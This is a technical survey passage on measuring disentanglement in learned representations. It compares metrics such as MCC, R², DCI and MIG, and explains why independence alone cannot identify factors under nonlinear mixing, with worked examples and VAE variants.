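The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) starts from the correlation between every factor and every coordinate. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) gives the usual formula. Here π assigns a different coordinate to each of the d factors, and the maximum is over all such assignments:

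MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, c_π(i))|

The matching makes the order of the coordinates irrelevant, and the absolute correlation does not depend on their scale or sign. A perfect score therefore means the factors were recovered up to reordering, rescaling and a constant shift. In the example, matching c₁ with z₁ and c₂ with z₂ gives a score of cos θ, which is 0.94 at 20° and 0.71 at 45°.

Ordinary correlation measures only straight-line relations. Suppose both factors follow bell curves and the code is (z₁³, z₂³). This code keeps the factors completely separate, but its MCC is only 0.77, lower than for the code that mixes them at 20°. Joshi and colleagues also study a version based on rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. The cubed code scores 1 on this version, because stretching each factor separately doesn't lower the score if it preserves the order of the values.

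For separated voices, engineers usually report a *signal-to-distortion ratio* (SDR) in decibels. The common scale-invariant version splits an output ŝ into a multiple of the true voice s and a remainder:

SDR = 10 log₁₀( Σ(αs)² / Σ(ŝ − αs)² ), with α = Σŝs / Σs²

The sums run over all samples of the recording. After the outputs have been matched to the voices, this measure permits the same ambiguity as MCC. For signals that average zero it is even a function of the correlation r, namely 10 log₁₀(r²/(1 − r²)). The 20° code scores 8.8 decibels and the 45° code scores 0. (An older version also allows for a short filter, so a slight change in tone doesn't count as distortion.)

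Decibels are more useful than correlations when separation is nearly perfect. Correlations of 0.99 and 0.999 look alike, but they correspond to 17 and 27 decibels, a tenfold difference in unwanted energy. In Bell and Sejnowski's network, the output that consisted almost entirely of one voice would score about 24 decibels or more if the voices were equally loud.

### Linear prediction

The *coefficient of determination*, R², uses the whole code at once. Let ẑⱼ be the best linear prediction of factor zⱼ from all the coordinates. Then

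R²ⱼ = 1 − E[(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)²] / Var(zⱼ)

and the overall score is the average over the factors. In the example, z₁ = c₁ cos θ − c₂ sin θ exactly, so R² is 1 at every angle. If a code has as many coordinates as there are factors, a linear R² of 1 means recovery up to an invertible linear mix. With a nonlinear prediction, an R² of 1 shows only that the code has kept the information.

Researchers often report R² alongside MCC because their theorems guarantee different things. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of single coordinates and R² where the theory concerns subspaces. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated images and sequences, uses the two metrics in the same way. MCC is more popular. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025, of which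 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on the DCI scores.

### The DCI scores

*Disentanglement*, *completeness* and *informativeness* (DCI) are three scores based on how much each coordinate helps to predict each factor. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, define them for K factors and L coordinates. One trains a *probe*, a model that predicts the factors from the code, and reads off the importance Rᵢⱼ of coordinate i for factor j. The importances for each factor are scaled to add up to 1. Disentanglement measures how far each coordinate concentrates on one factor:

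Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, with ρᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ

The weights ρᵢ keep unused coordinates from affecting the result. Completeness measures how far each factor concentrates on one coordinate:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

The overall score C is the average of these. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. D and C correspond to what Ridgeway and Mozer call modularity and compactness.

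For a linear probe, a common choice of importance is the absolute size of the weights, which *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) also uses. At 20° the weights for each factor are 0.94 and 0.34 in size. Dividing by their sum gives 0.73 and 0.27, so

D = 1 + 0.73 log₂ 0.73 + 0.27 log₂ 0.27 ≈ 0.16

Completeness is also 0.16, and informativeness is 1. At 45° the two importances are equal, so D and C are 0. Both scores fall steeply for small rotations. At 5°, D has dropped to 0.60, while MCC is still 0.996.

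Much of this depends on how one measures importance. With squared weights instead of absolute ones, D at 20° would be 0.48. The type of probe also matters. Eastwood and colleagues scored several codes on photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. Raw pixels had a D of 0.22 with neural network probes and 0.84 with random forests (collections of decision trees), and the latter score was higher than that of any learned code in the comparison. This may be because trees can pick out single pixels, and a pixel in the corner of a photograph may depend on little except the background colour.

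Eastwood and colleagues proved that if L = K and D, C and I are all 1 with a linear probe, the code matches the factors up to order and sign, provided that all variables have been scaled to variance 1. With an invertible, smooth nonlinear probe, each factor may also be stretched separately. This second result requires an importance measure that is zero only if the probe ignores the coordinate. Measures based on average performance can fail this condition, because a coordinate that helps some predictions and harms others may contribute zero on average.

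They also added a score for *explicitness*, meaning how easily a probe can extract the factors. It comes from training probes of increasing capacity κ, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plotting the prediction loss of each:

E = 1 − A / (½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*))

A is the area between this curve and the lowest loss the code achieves, ℓ_b is the loss of a trivial guess, and ℓ* is the best possible loss. If the simplest probe does as well as any other, E is 1. When the simplest probe is linear, I = E = 1 means the code recovers the factors up to an invertible linear mix. Across 30 codes, E correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear probes on new tasks, while D and C correlated much more weakly. But the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors or whether a factor was above its median, which is close to what E measures.

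### The mutual information gap

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) replaces the probe with mutual information, so it can detect relations of any shape. For each factor, one finds the coordinates c₍₁₎ and c₍₂₎ that share the most and second most information with it:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [I(zⱼ; c₍₁₎) − I(zⱼ; c₍₂₎)] / H(zⱼ)

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) estimates these quantities by sorting the values into 20 bins. If the factors in the rotation example are normally distributed, the gap in the numerator is about 1.5 bits at 20° and 0 at 45°. The entropy in the denominator grows as the bins become finer, so MIG at 20° is about 0.4 with 20 bins but about 0.25 with 100, even with unlimited data.

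MIG is often used to measure disentanglement, but Locatello and colleagues point out that it is closer to completeness. Suppose colour a and size b each take the values 0 to 9, and a code has one coordinate equal to 10a + b and another that is pure noise. MIG is a perfect 1 because the first coordinate alone determines both factors. The disentanglement score D, computed with a nonlinear probe, would be 0 for the same reason. In practice, sorting the first coordinate into 20 bins would group its values in fives. Colour would still be readable, but only one of the 3.3 bits about size would remain, and the measured MIG would be 0.65.

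### Holding one factor fixed

Two other scores are named after training methods, β-VAE and FactorVAE. Both use data in which one factor stays the same while the rest vary, so they need a way to generate such data or a large labelled collection.

To compute the β-VAE score, Locatello and colleagues draw 64 pairs of observations that share the value of one randomly chosen factor. They take the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair, coordinate by coordinate, and average over the pairs. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

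*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) writes out the FactorVAE score. It uses a batch B of observations that share the value of one factor and compares each coordinate's variance in the batch with its variance in the whole data set:

v̂ⱼ = Var_B(cⱼ) / Var_data(cⱼ)

The coordinate with the smallest ratio is paired with the shared factor. After many batches, each coordinate is assigned to the factor it was paired with most often, and the score is the fraction of new batches for which this assignment is right.

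Neither score measures the amount of mixing. When z₁ is fixed in the 20° code, the ratio is 0.12 for c₁ and 0.88 for c₂, so c₁ is always chosen and the score is 1. At 44° the ratios are 0.48 and 0.52, and c₁ is still always chosen. The choice becomes random only at 45°, where accuracy drops to 1/2. The β-VAE score behaves the same way.

### Why the scores disagree about a rotated code

| Measure | What a perfect score permits | Score at 20° | Score at 45° |
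|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Reordering and rescaling | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| SDR (no upper limit) | Reordering and rescaling | 8.8 dB | 0 dB |
| Linear R² | Any invertible linear mix | 1 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement (absolute linear weights) | Several coordinates for one factor | 0.16 | 0 |
| MIG (20 bins) | Several factors in one coordinate | About 0.4 | 0 |
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | Some mixing of factors | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |

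The gap between 0.94 and 0.16 comes from how the two measures treat the smaller weight. The unwanted factor accounts for 12% of the variance of each coordinate, which lowers the correlation only slightly. But its share of the absolute weights is 27%, and an entropy computed from shares of 73% and 27% is close to its maximum. The mixing does not affect R², because a linear readout can undo it.

The right score depends on what a theorem or an application requires. An MCC of 0.71 is no evidence against a theorem that guarantees recovery only up to a linear mix, and an R² of 1 is not enough for someone who wants to interpret single neurons. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) consider a rotated code fully disentangled because its factors remain independent. They think a good measure should correct for the rotation instead of lowering the score. This agrees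 with definitions that require one subspace per factor, but such a measure can't test whether the individual coordinates are meaningful.

Such disagreements also occur for trained networks. Locatello and colleagues show two networks that look about equally disentangled in the pictures produced by varying their coordinates. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement score of 0.77, and the other has 0.33 and 0.94, so either could be presented as clearly better depending on the metric.

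### Stand-ins for the true factors

When the true factors of a set of videos are unknown, *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, to propose factors such as hair colour and to label each video. The same models can also judge an intervention on the code. One swaps the coordinates for one factor between two videos, decodes the results into new videos, and uses the model to identify which properties have changed. Ideally, only the swapped factor changes. This tests how the coordinates affect the video, whereas MCC and DCI measure only their statistical association with the factors. The result still depends on the labels, because a model that confuses blonde with light brown hair makes even a perfect code look worse.

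For text, Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar so that they knew the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of each one. But nobody knows whether a language model's own factors divide up into these same properties.

### Correlated factors

A score can mislead even when the true factors are known. To find out when this happens, Joshi and colleagues constructed encoders by hand instead of training them. They drew random values for the factors, typically 1,000 samples of five factors, and applied a chosen transformation. They knew exactly how well each code separated the factors, so they could attribute any wrong score to the measure.

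Correlation between the factors turned out to distort MCC. If two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the correlation between z₁ and a coordinate az₁ + bz₂ is

(a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ)

For the 20° code with ρ = 0.9, the matched correlations are 0.99 and 0.97, so MCC rises from 0.94 to about 0.98 even though the encoder has not changed. The two factors are now strongly correlated, so mixing in the unwanted one lowers the matched correlations less. R² stays at 1, and the DCI disentanglement score falls only from 0.16 to 0.15.

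Joshi and colleagues analysed the mixture c₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and c₂ = εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1. The correlation between each code variable and its matching factor approaches 1 as ρ, the correlation between the two factors, approaches 1 or −1, and it is lowest at ρ = −ε. In their experiments, mixed codes reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of up to 0.97.

Correlation between the factors can also lower MCC. At 45°, a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 0.71 to 0.60, because one coordinate is proportional to the sum of the factors and correlates strongly with both, while the other is proportional to their difference and has a correlation of only 0.22 with either. A high MCC on correlated factors is therefore weak evidence of recovery, and comparing MCC across data sets with different correlations can be misleading in either direction.

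The DCI disentanglement score had the opposite weakness in these experiments. With ten factors, it fell almost to zero under even moderate mixing, so a code that had kept all the information scored almost the same as a useless one.

### Missing and redundant factors

Joshi and colleagues also tested codes that omit some factors and represent the rest perfectly. MCC stayed at 1 even when nine of ten independent factors were missing, because their version averages only over matched pairs. Averaging over all ten factors, counting each missing one as zero, would give 0.1, so it matters which version a paper uses. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors omitted, to about 0.1 with one factor left.

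The results for DCI are less clear. Joshi and colleagues proved that D and C approach 1 as the sample grows, however many independent factors are missing, because the importances for a factor that nothing can predict go to zero and the factor drops out of the weighted average. But in one of their experiments, D declined steadily as factors were removed. The scaling of the importances may explain the difference. If the importances for each factor are scaled to add up to 1, as in the definition by Eastwood and colleagues, a missing factor counts as much as any other, even though its importances are mostly due to chance. Informativeness falls either way, which is a reason to report it with D and C.

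Removing a factor loses no information if it can be computed from the factors that remain. When one factor was the cube of another, a nonlinear probe could compute it from the other, so R² and D correctly stayed near 1 after it was removed. When a factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, every measure either registered its removal as a loss of information or did not respond to the removal of any factor. A good enough probe should be able to learn such a relation, so for R² the failure may be due more to the probe than to the measure.

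Redundancy can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If z₂ = z₁³ and the code contains both, a tree-based probe can predict either factor from either coordinate. The importance then spreads over both coordinates, so D drops below 1 even though each coordinate represents exactly one factor.

### Codes with more coordinates than factors

Researchers who study trained networks rarely know how many factors there are, and the networks usually have far more coordinates than factors. Joshi and colleagues found that no measure handled all such codes correctly.

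In one test, every coordinate was a different linear mix of all the factors. The DCI disentanglement score (D) rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, even though the code was no less mixed. This is probably because, among many random mixtures, a few happen to weight one factor much more than the others. The probe can predict the factors from those coordinates alone, and the coordinates it doesn't use have no weight in D.

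MCC understates recovery when a factor occupies several coordinates. In the sine-and-cosine code for an angle z distributed evenly over a full turn, the correlation between z and its sine is 0.78, and the correlation with its cosine is 0. MCC can use only one of the two. Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over more and more coordinates, and MCC fell from about 0.85 with two per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though the factors remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1, because no coordinate depended on more than one factor.

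All the main measures were stable when the additional coordinates were rescaled duplicates of single factors. *CausalVerse* handles surplus coordinates by selecting a subset and then computing MCC as usual, but this cannot help when one factor needs several coordinates.

### How well noise scores

With few samples, even a random code correlates with the factors by chance. If n is the number of samples, such a correlation is typically about 1/√n in size. MCC looks for the best match among m coordinates, and the largest of m chance values is about √(2 log m) times the typical size. Joshi and colleagues therefore estimate the MCC of pure noise as roughly

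√(2 log m / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. For 4,096 coordinates, as in some language models, and 400 samples, this noise floor is 0.20. The number of factors does not appear in the formula because each factor gets its own search through the coordinates.

In their experiments, pure noise scored much higher than this. Its MCC was 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples and as many coordinates as factors. For comparison, they give the formula's value of 0.48, which corresponds to 10 coordinates and 20 samples. They attribute the gap to the roughness of the approximation and to the larger chance correlations in small samples. These reasons seem too weak if the experiment really was that size, because the largest of ten chance correlations from 20 samples averages only about 0.42, and no matching can average more than that. The direction of the effect is certain, but the figure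 of 0.83 needs checking.

Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable whenever m/n is above 0.1, but their own formula suggests that reliability doesn't depend on the ratio alone. With 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples, the ratio is again one half, but the noise floor is only 0.08. Scoring a random code of the same size is safer than relying on either rule.

R² stayed near 0 for noise because Joshi and colleagues measured it on held-out samples. A linear regression fitted to 20 samples with 10 random coordinates would explain about half the variance in those same samples.

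### The earlier review

Carbonneau and colleagues tested 13 measures on constructed codes. They divide the measures into three families, based on interventions, predictors and information. Most of their tests used eight independent factors and 20,000 samples, so the results provide little evidence about correlated factors or very small samples.

One test mixed each factor with its neighbour in a ring:

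cⱼ = (1 − α)zⱼ + αzⱼ₋₁

The β-VAE score remained perfect even at α = 1/2, when every coordinate was the average of two factors. Each factor still affected a different pair of coordinates, which was enough for the classifier. But the code had lost information needed to recover the eight factors, because adding 1 to every second factor and subtracting 1 from the others leaves all eight averages the same.

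Another test gradually replaced a perfect code with noise. Most measures ended near 0, but DCI disentanglement and completeness were still above 0.3 for pure noise when the probe was a *lasso*, a linear regression that favours few nonzero weights. The lasso had set most weights to zero, and the few left looked like clear links between single factors and single coordinates. Since there were 20,000 samples, this is a different problem from the noise floor of MCC. It would have been visible in the informativeness score.

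The lasso also failed on duplicated coordinates. When each of four factors had two identical coordinates, it used only one of them, so completeness was 1 instead of the correct 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67. A random forest gave 0.7. With two factors and four copies of each, the forest's score fell to 0.4. MIG was 0 in both cases because it compares only the best two coordinates, so it does not distinguish two copies from four.

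These differences between measures affect which network a researcher would choose. Carbonneau and colleagues trained networks with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets and ranked them by every measure. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were reversed. By contrast, Locatello and colleagues found that most measures were strongly correlated on dSprites and its variants, but less so on other data.

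Carbonneau and colleagues concluded that DCI with a random forest was the best all-round choice, if one tunes the forest carefully and has enough data. Joshi and colleagues also consider DCI reliable, along with MCC and R², when the factors are independent and the code has as many coordinates as there are factors. Carbonneau and colleagues advise making the code larger than the set of measured factors, to leave room for complex factors and unmeasured ones. With such larger codes, however, Joshi and colleagues saw the DCI disentanglement score rise for a thoroughly mixed code.

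### What a careful evaluation reports

Each measure misses something, so an evaluation needs several. Reporting MCC with linear R² shows whether a low MCC comes from lost information or only from mixing. For example, the 45° code has an R² of 1, but a code that had lost a factor would not. Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness should also be reported together, along with the type of probe and the measure of importance. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend scoring each factor separately, since an average of 0.8 may mean that all factors are moderately well recovered or that one in five is missing. They also advise repeating the measurement and reporting how much the scores vary.

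A random code with the same numbers of coordinates, samples and factors should be scored with the same procedure. If it has an MCC of 0.35, a trained encoder with 0.4 has recovered very little. Mueller and colleagues scored a randomly initialised network as such a baseline. They also scored the language model's original neurons, which shows whether the additional processing helped.

The number of samples matters even without this comparison. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI needed at least about 500 samples to settle, and that R² needed as many when the code was nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues found that rankings were fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less stable with 100. Carbonneau and colleagues estimate that the random-forest version of DCI can still be off by 0.03 with 10,000 samples, so a smaller difference between two encoders may not be real.

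Readers need the correlations between the true factors to interpret an MCC. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when the factors are correlated, but R² cannot show whether single coordinates match single factors. Researchers who control the data can avoid the problem by testing on uncorrelated factors. Mueller and colleagues made properties such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter occur together in the training sentences but kept them uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature could not score well merely by reflecting that association.

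## Why independence alone fails when the mixing is nonlinear

Linear ICA works because only a few rotations of the whitened signals give independent outputs, and those rotations recover the sources. An encoder that can be any smooth invertible function has far more freedom. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that infinitely many codes have independent coordinates if the mixing function is unrestricted. They also showed how to construct families of such codes, which can mix the factors thoroughly.

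### A recording that passes for a source

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) distinguishes two constructions in the 1999 paper. The older one comes from Darmois, who showed in 1952 that for any two quantities x₁ and x₂ one can compute a third that is independent of x₁. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the formula:

u = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

The variable u is the share of cases with the same x₁ in which the second quantity is lower than its observed value. Whatever x₁ is, u is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x₁.

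The two microphones record x₁ = 2z₁ + 3z₂ and x₂ = 2z₁ + z₂, where both voices are uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3. Let u be the fraction of x₂'s possible range, given x₁, that lies below the observed x₂. When x₁ is 0, x₂ is evenly distributed between −2.3 and 2.3, so a reading of x₂ = 2 gives u = 0.93. When x₁ is 5, x₂ lies between 1.5 and 4.0, and the same reading gives u = 0.19. The code (x₁, u) has independent coordinates and loses no information, but its first coordinate is still a mixture of both voices. Linear ICA cannot produce this code because u is not a weighted sum of the recordings.

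Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one could start from almost any other combination of the recordings instead of x₁ and construct a partner for it in the same way. One can then stretch each coordinate separately until it has the same distribution as a true source. Assumptions about the shape of these distributions, such as non-Gaussianity, therefore don't help identify the true sources.

### A rotation that depends on distance

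The other construction rearranges the factors without changing their joint distribution. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance r from the origin:

r = √(z₁² + z₂²)

c₁ = z₁ cos r − z₂ sin r

c₂ = z₁ sin r + z₂ cos r

| Factors | Distance and angle | Code |
|---|---|---|
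| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.44, 0.24) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.54, 0.84) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (−0.83, 1.82) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | (−2.97, 0.42) |

Only the first factor changes from row to row, but both coordinates of the code change, and the points trace out a spiral.

The new coordinates are still independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. In polar coordinates, the function takes (r, φ) to (r, φ + r), so it rotates each circle around the origin by an angle equal to its radius. This preserves area, so the function doesn't squeeze points together or spread them out. The joint density of the two original Gaussians is constant around each circle, so the rotation leaves it unchanged.

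Rotating all points by the same angle also preserves the distribution, but a linear readout can undo that rotation, whereas it cannot undo the spiral. The best linear prediction of either factor from the spiral code has an R² of 0.63, and the MCC is 0.76. If the angle is three times the distance, the MCC falls to 0.13. Every multiple of the distance gives a different code, so there are infinitely many such codes.

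Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are the width and position of a shape, in suitable units, and that g is the program that draws it. A second program takes (c₁, c₂) as input, unwinds the spiral and then draws the shape with g. If both programs are given independent Gaussian inputs, they produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learner given only pictures therefore cannot determine which program made them, however many it is given.

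### From Gaussians to other distributions

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem that covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. For such factors there are infinitely many invertible functions h with two properties. First, h(z) has the same distribution as z. Second, at almost every point,

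∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

so each new coordinate responds to every factor. The proof converts the factors to Gaussians and mixes them there:

1. Replace each factor by the share of its distribution that lies below its value. The result is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each of these numbers by the value that has the same share of a standard Gaussian below it.
3. Rotate or reflect the Gaussians with a matrix that has no zero entries.
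4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time.

For example, take two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, and a rotation by 45°. Converting to Gaussians maps the point (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0), which the rotation leaves in place, so it converts back to (0.5, 0.5). The point (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28), rotates to (−0.91, 0.91) and converts back to (0.18, 0.82). The two points differ only in the second factor, but their codes differ in both coordinates. Rotating the uniform factors directly would have made them dependent, as Comon's theorem implies. Converting them to Gaussians before the rotation and back afterwards keeps them independent, but makes the function nonlinear.

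With three factors, one suitable matrix has 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else. The distance-dependent rotation could also replace the matrix in step 3. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes a more general version that stops after step 1 and applies any function that rearranges the unit square, or a cube in higher dimensions, without changing volumes.

A simpler argument covers discrete factors, such as those in dSprites, which the theorem does not. Every combination of factor values is equally common in dSprites, so reassigning the combinations to the images in any order gives factors that are just as independent as the originals.

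The problem remains when the factors are dependent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that no fixed distribution of the factors is enough to make them identifiable. One can make dependent factors independent with Darmois's construction, mix them, and then reverse the construction. Even a learner that knew the exact distribution of the factors could not tell the original factors from the mixed ones.

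### What the theorem rules out

Suppose a method finds a code that is perfectly disentangled for the factors z. The rival factors h(z) would have produced the same data, but that code is completely entangled for them. The method receives only the data, so it returns the same code in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown that the solution is not unique. According to Locatello and colleagues, their theorem is new mainly because it constructs rivals in which every coordinate depends on every factor.

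This rules out any general guarantee for methods that rely only on independence, but it does not show that a model will learn a bad code. A program that unwinds a spiral before drawing a shape is more complicated than one that draws the shape directly, and a neural network might find the simpler program first. Locatello and colleagues call such built-in preferences *inductive biases*. They stress that a method succeeds only if the model favours particular solutions and the data came from a solution of that kind.

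The theorem also assumes that every alternative mixing function is allowed. If we know that the true function belongs to a restricted class, the alternatives may fall outside it. The proof also assumes that we have separate observations in no particular order and know nothing else about them. Time order or additional measurements could therefore distinguish codes that are equivalent under the theorem.

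Simon and colleagues' recovery theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, although they present it as a challenge to that result. Their theorem requires changes in different factors to move the data in perpendicular directions, while the theorem of Locatello and colleagues has no such condition. In the spiral example, if the data are the two factors themselves, the true account meets this requirement. The rival account violates it because, at the point (2, 0), small changes to c₁ and c₂ move the data in directions whose inner product is −2 instead of 0.

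### Autoencoders trained for independent codes

Researchers kept trying to separate nonlinear mixtures after the 1999 result. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) lists attempts from 1995 onwards that made the outputs of a neural network share as little information as possible. From about 2017, most work on disentanglement used the *variational autoencoder* (VAE).

An autoencoder combines an encoder with a decoder, which tries to reconstruct each picture from its code. In a VAE, the encoder returns a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate. The decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so the code contains deliberate noise. The *β-VAE*, which Higgins and co-workers introduced in 2017, maximises the average over all pictures of

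E[log p(x | c)] − β KL(q(c | x) ‖ p(c))

The first term measures how probable the original picture x is under the decoder, given the noisy code c. Better reconstructions give higher values.

The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another, which is zero only if they are the same. Here it compares q(c | x), the encoder's distribution for one picture, with p(c), a fixed distribution in which all coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. For this kind of encoder, it equals

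½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture adds nothing to the divergence penalty, but it carries no information about the picture. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 is informative and adds 2.3.

The number β sets the weight of the penalty and equals 1 in an ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the informative coordinate above adds a penalty of 9.2 instead of 2.3, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 9.2. Locatello and colleagues cite an argument by Burgess and co-workers that a network with such limited capacity will concentrate on whichever factor most reduces the reconstruction error. Their *AnnealedVAE* raises the capacity gradually during training so that the network can learn one factor at a time.

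### Penalising total correlation

A large β makes reconstructions worse, because it discourages the code from carrying information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed which part of the penalty does this. Averaged over the data set, the divergence is the sum of three parts:

I(c; n) + KL(q(c) ‖ Πⱼ q(cⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(cⱼ) ‖ p(cⱼ))

The first part is the information that the code contains about which picture n it came from. In the second and third parts, q(c) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The second part, the *total correlation*, compares q(c) with a distribution in which the coordinates are independent but each keeps its own distribution. It is zero only when the coordinates are independent, and it is 0.83 for two Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.9. The third part measures how far each coordinate's own distribution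 departs from a standard Gaussian.

Chen and colleagues attributed the success of β-VAE to its penalty on total correlation, so they applied the extra weight only to that term. Their *β-TCVAE* maximises the ordinary VAE objective minus (β − 1) times the total correlation. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently proposed *FactorVAE*, which has the same objective with γ in place of β − 1.

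The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation. FactorVAE trains an additional network to distinguish real codes from codes whose coordinates have been shuffled between pictures. Shuffling removes any dependence between the coordinates, so the two are hard to tell apart only if the real coordinates are already nearly independent. β-TCVAE uses no additional network and calculates an approximate, somewhat biased value from the small batch of pictures in each training step.

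Kim and Mnih obtained higher disentanglement scores than β-VAE at the same quality of reconstruction. Chen and colleagues found the same advantage in MIG on dSprites and synthetic faces. Networks with a lower total correlation also tended to have a higher MIG. Removing the penalty on the information part made no significant difference.

The spiral preserves independence. Its total correlation is zero, and each of its coordinates is a standard Gaussian. If the encoder's noise could have any shape and the decoder could unwind the spiral, the objective would have the same value for the spiral as for the true factors, however its terms were weighted. The penalties therefore can't explain why these networks often favour the right axes.

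### How diagonal noise favours some axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the variational autoencoder's preference for particular axes to the encoder's noise. The encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. Designers chose this form mainly because it is easy to compute. If the noise could have any covariance matrix, rotating the code and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the objective unchanged.

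Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three pixel values:

(4c₁ + c₂, −3c₁ + c₂, 5c₁ − c₂)

Noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂² in the two coordinates adds an average squared error of

50σ₁² + 3σ₂²

because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. For informative coordinates, the penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through log σ₁² + log σ₂², so a fixed penalty means a fixed product σ₁σ₂ = s. The smallest possible error is then 2√(50 × 3) s, or 24.5s. The network reaches it by adding much less noise to c₁, which has the larger effect on the pixels.

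Rotating the code by 45° changes the two weights to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest possible error to 52.4s. Both coordinates now have large effects, so neither can tolerate much noise. The best rotation is about 5° from the original code and gives an error of 23.2s. Its two coordinates change the pixels in exactly perpendicular directions. For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version of this result, assuming that each coordinate either has little noise or is ignored by the decoder. Their approximation of the penalty was accurate to within 3% for at least 90% of the training time on all five data sets they tested.

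They also trained a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix for the noise. On dSprites, its average disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the normal β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder without noise. On artificial data with a linear mixing function, the normal β-VAE scored 0.99 and the full-covariance version 0.71. Because the two versions differ in the form of the noise, these results are good evidence for the explanation. However, a score of 0.33 on dSprites is still far from recovering the factors.

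The preferred axes depend on how strongly different changes affect the pixels, so they may not match the true factors. If two factors have perpendicular and equally strong effects, as the horizontal and vertical positions of a disc do, every rotation gives the same error, so the mechanism does not single out any axes. The mechanism also cannot be the only source of disentanglement, because *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports related phenomena in generative adversarial networks, which turn random numbers into pictures and normally have no encoder to add noise to.

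### A study of more than 12,000 networks

By 2019 there were many variants of the VAE, and each new paper reported better scores. Locatello and colleagues compared six under the same conditions: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of *DIP-VAE*, which penalises correlations between coordinates directly. They trained each method on seven data sets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, 12,600 networks in all. A *random seed* fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.

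Four of the data sets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D (pictures of cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The other three were versions of dSprites, one with randomly coloured shapes, one with a noisy background and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. All networks had the same convolutional architecture and a code with ten coordinates. Locatello and colleagues trained each network for 300,000 steps and scored it with six measures of disentanglement.

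As the penalties grew stronger, the total correlation of the noisy codes generally fell, as intended. But the total correlation of the means μⱼ, which people usually take as the code when they use a trained encoder, generally rose. Noise can hide a dependence between the means, so that if two means each have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, adding independent noise of variance 0.9 to each lowers the correlation to 0.09. Only the first version of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between the means, kept those correlations consistently low.

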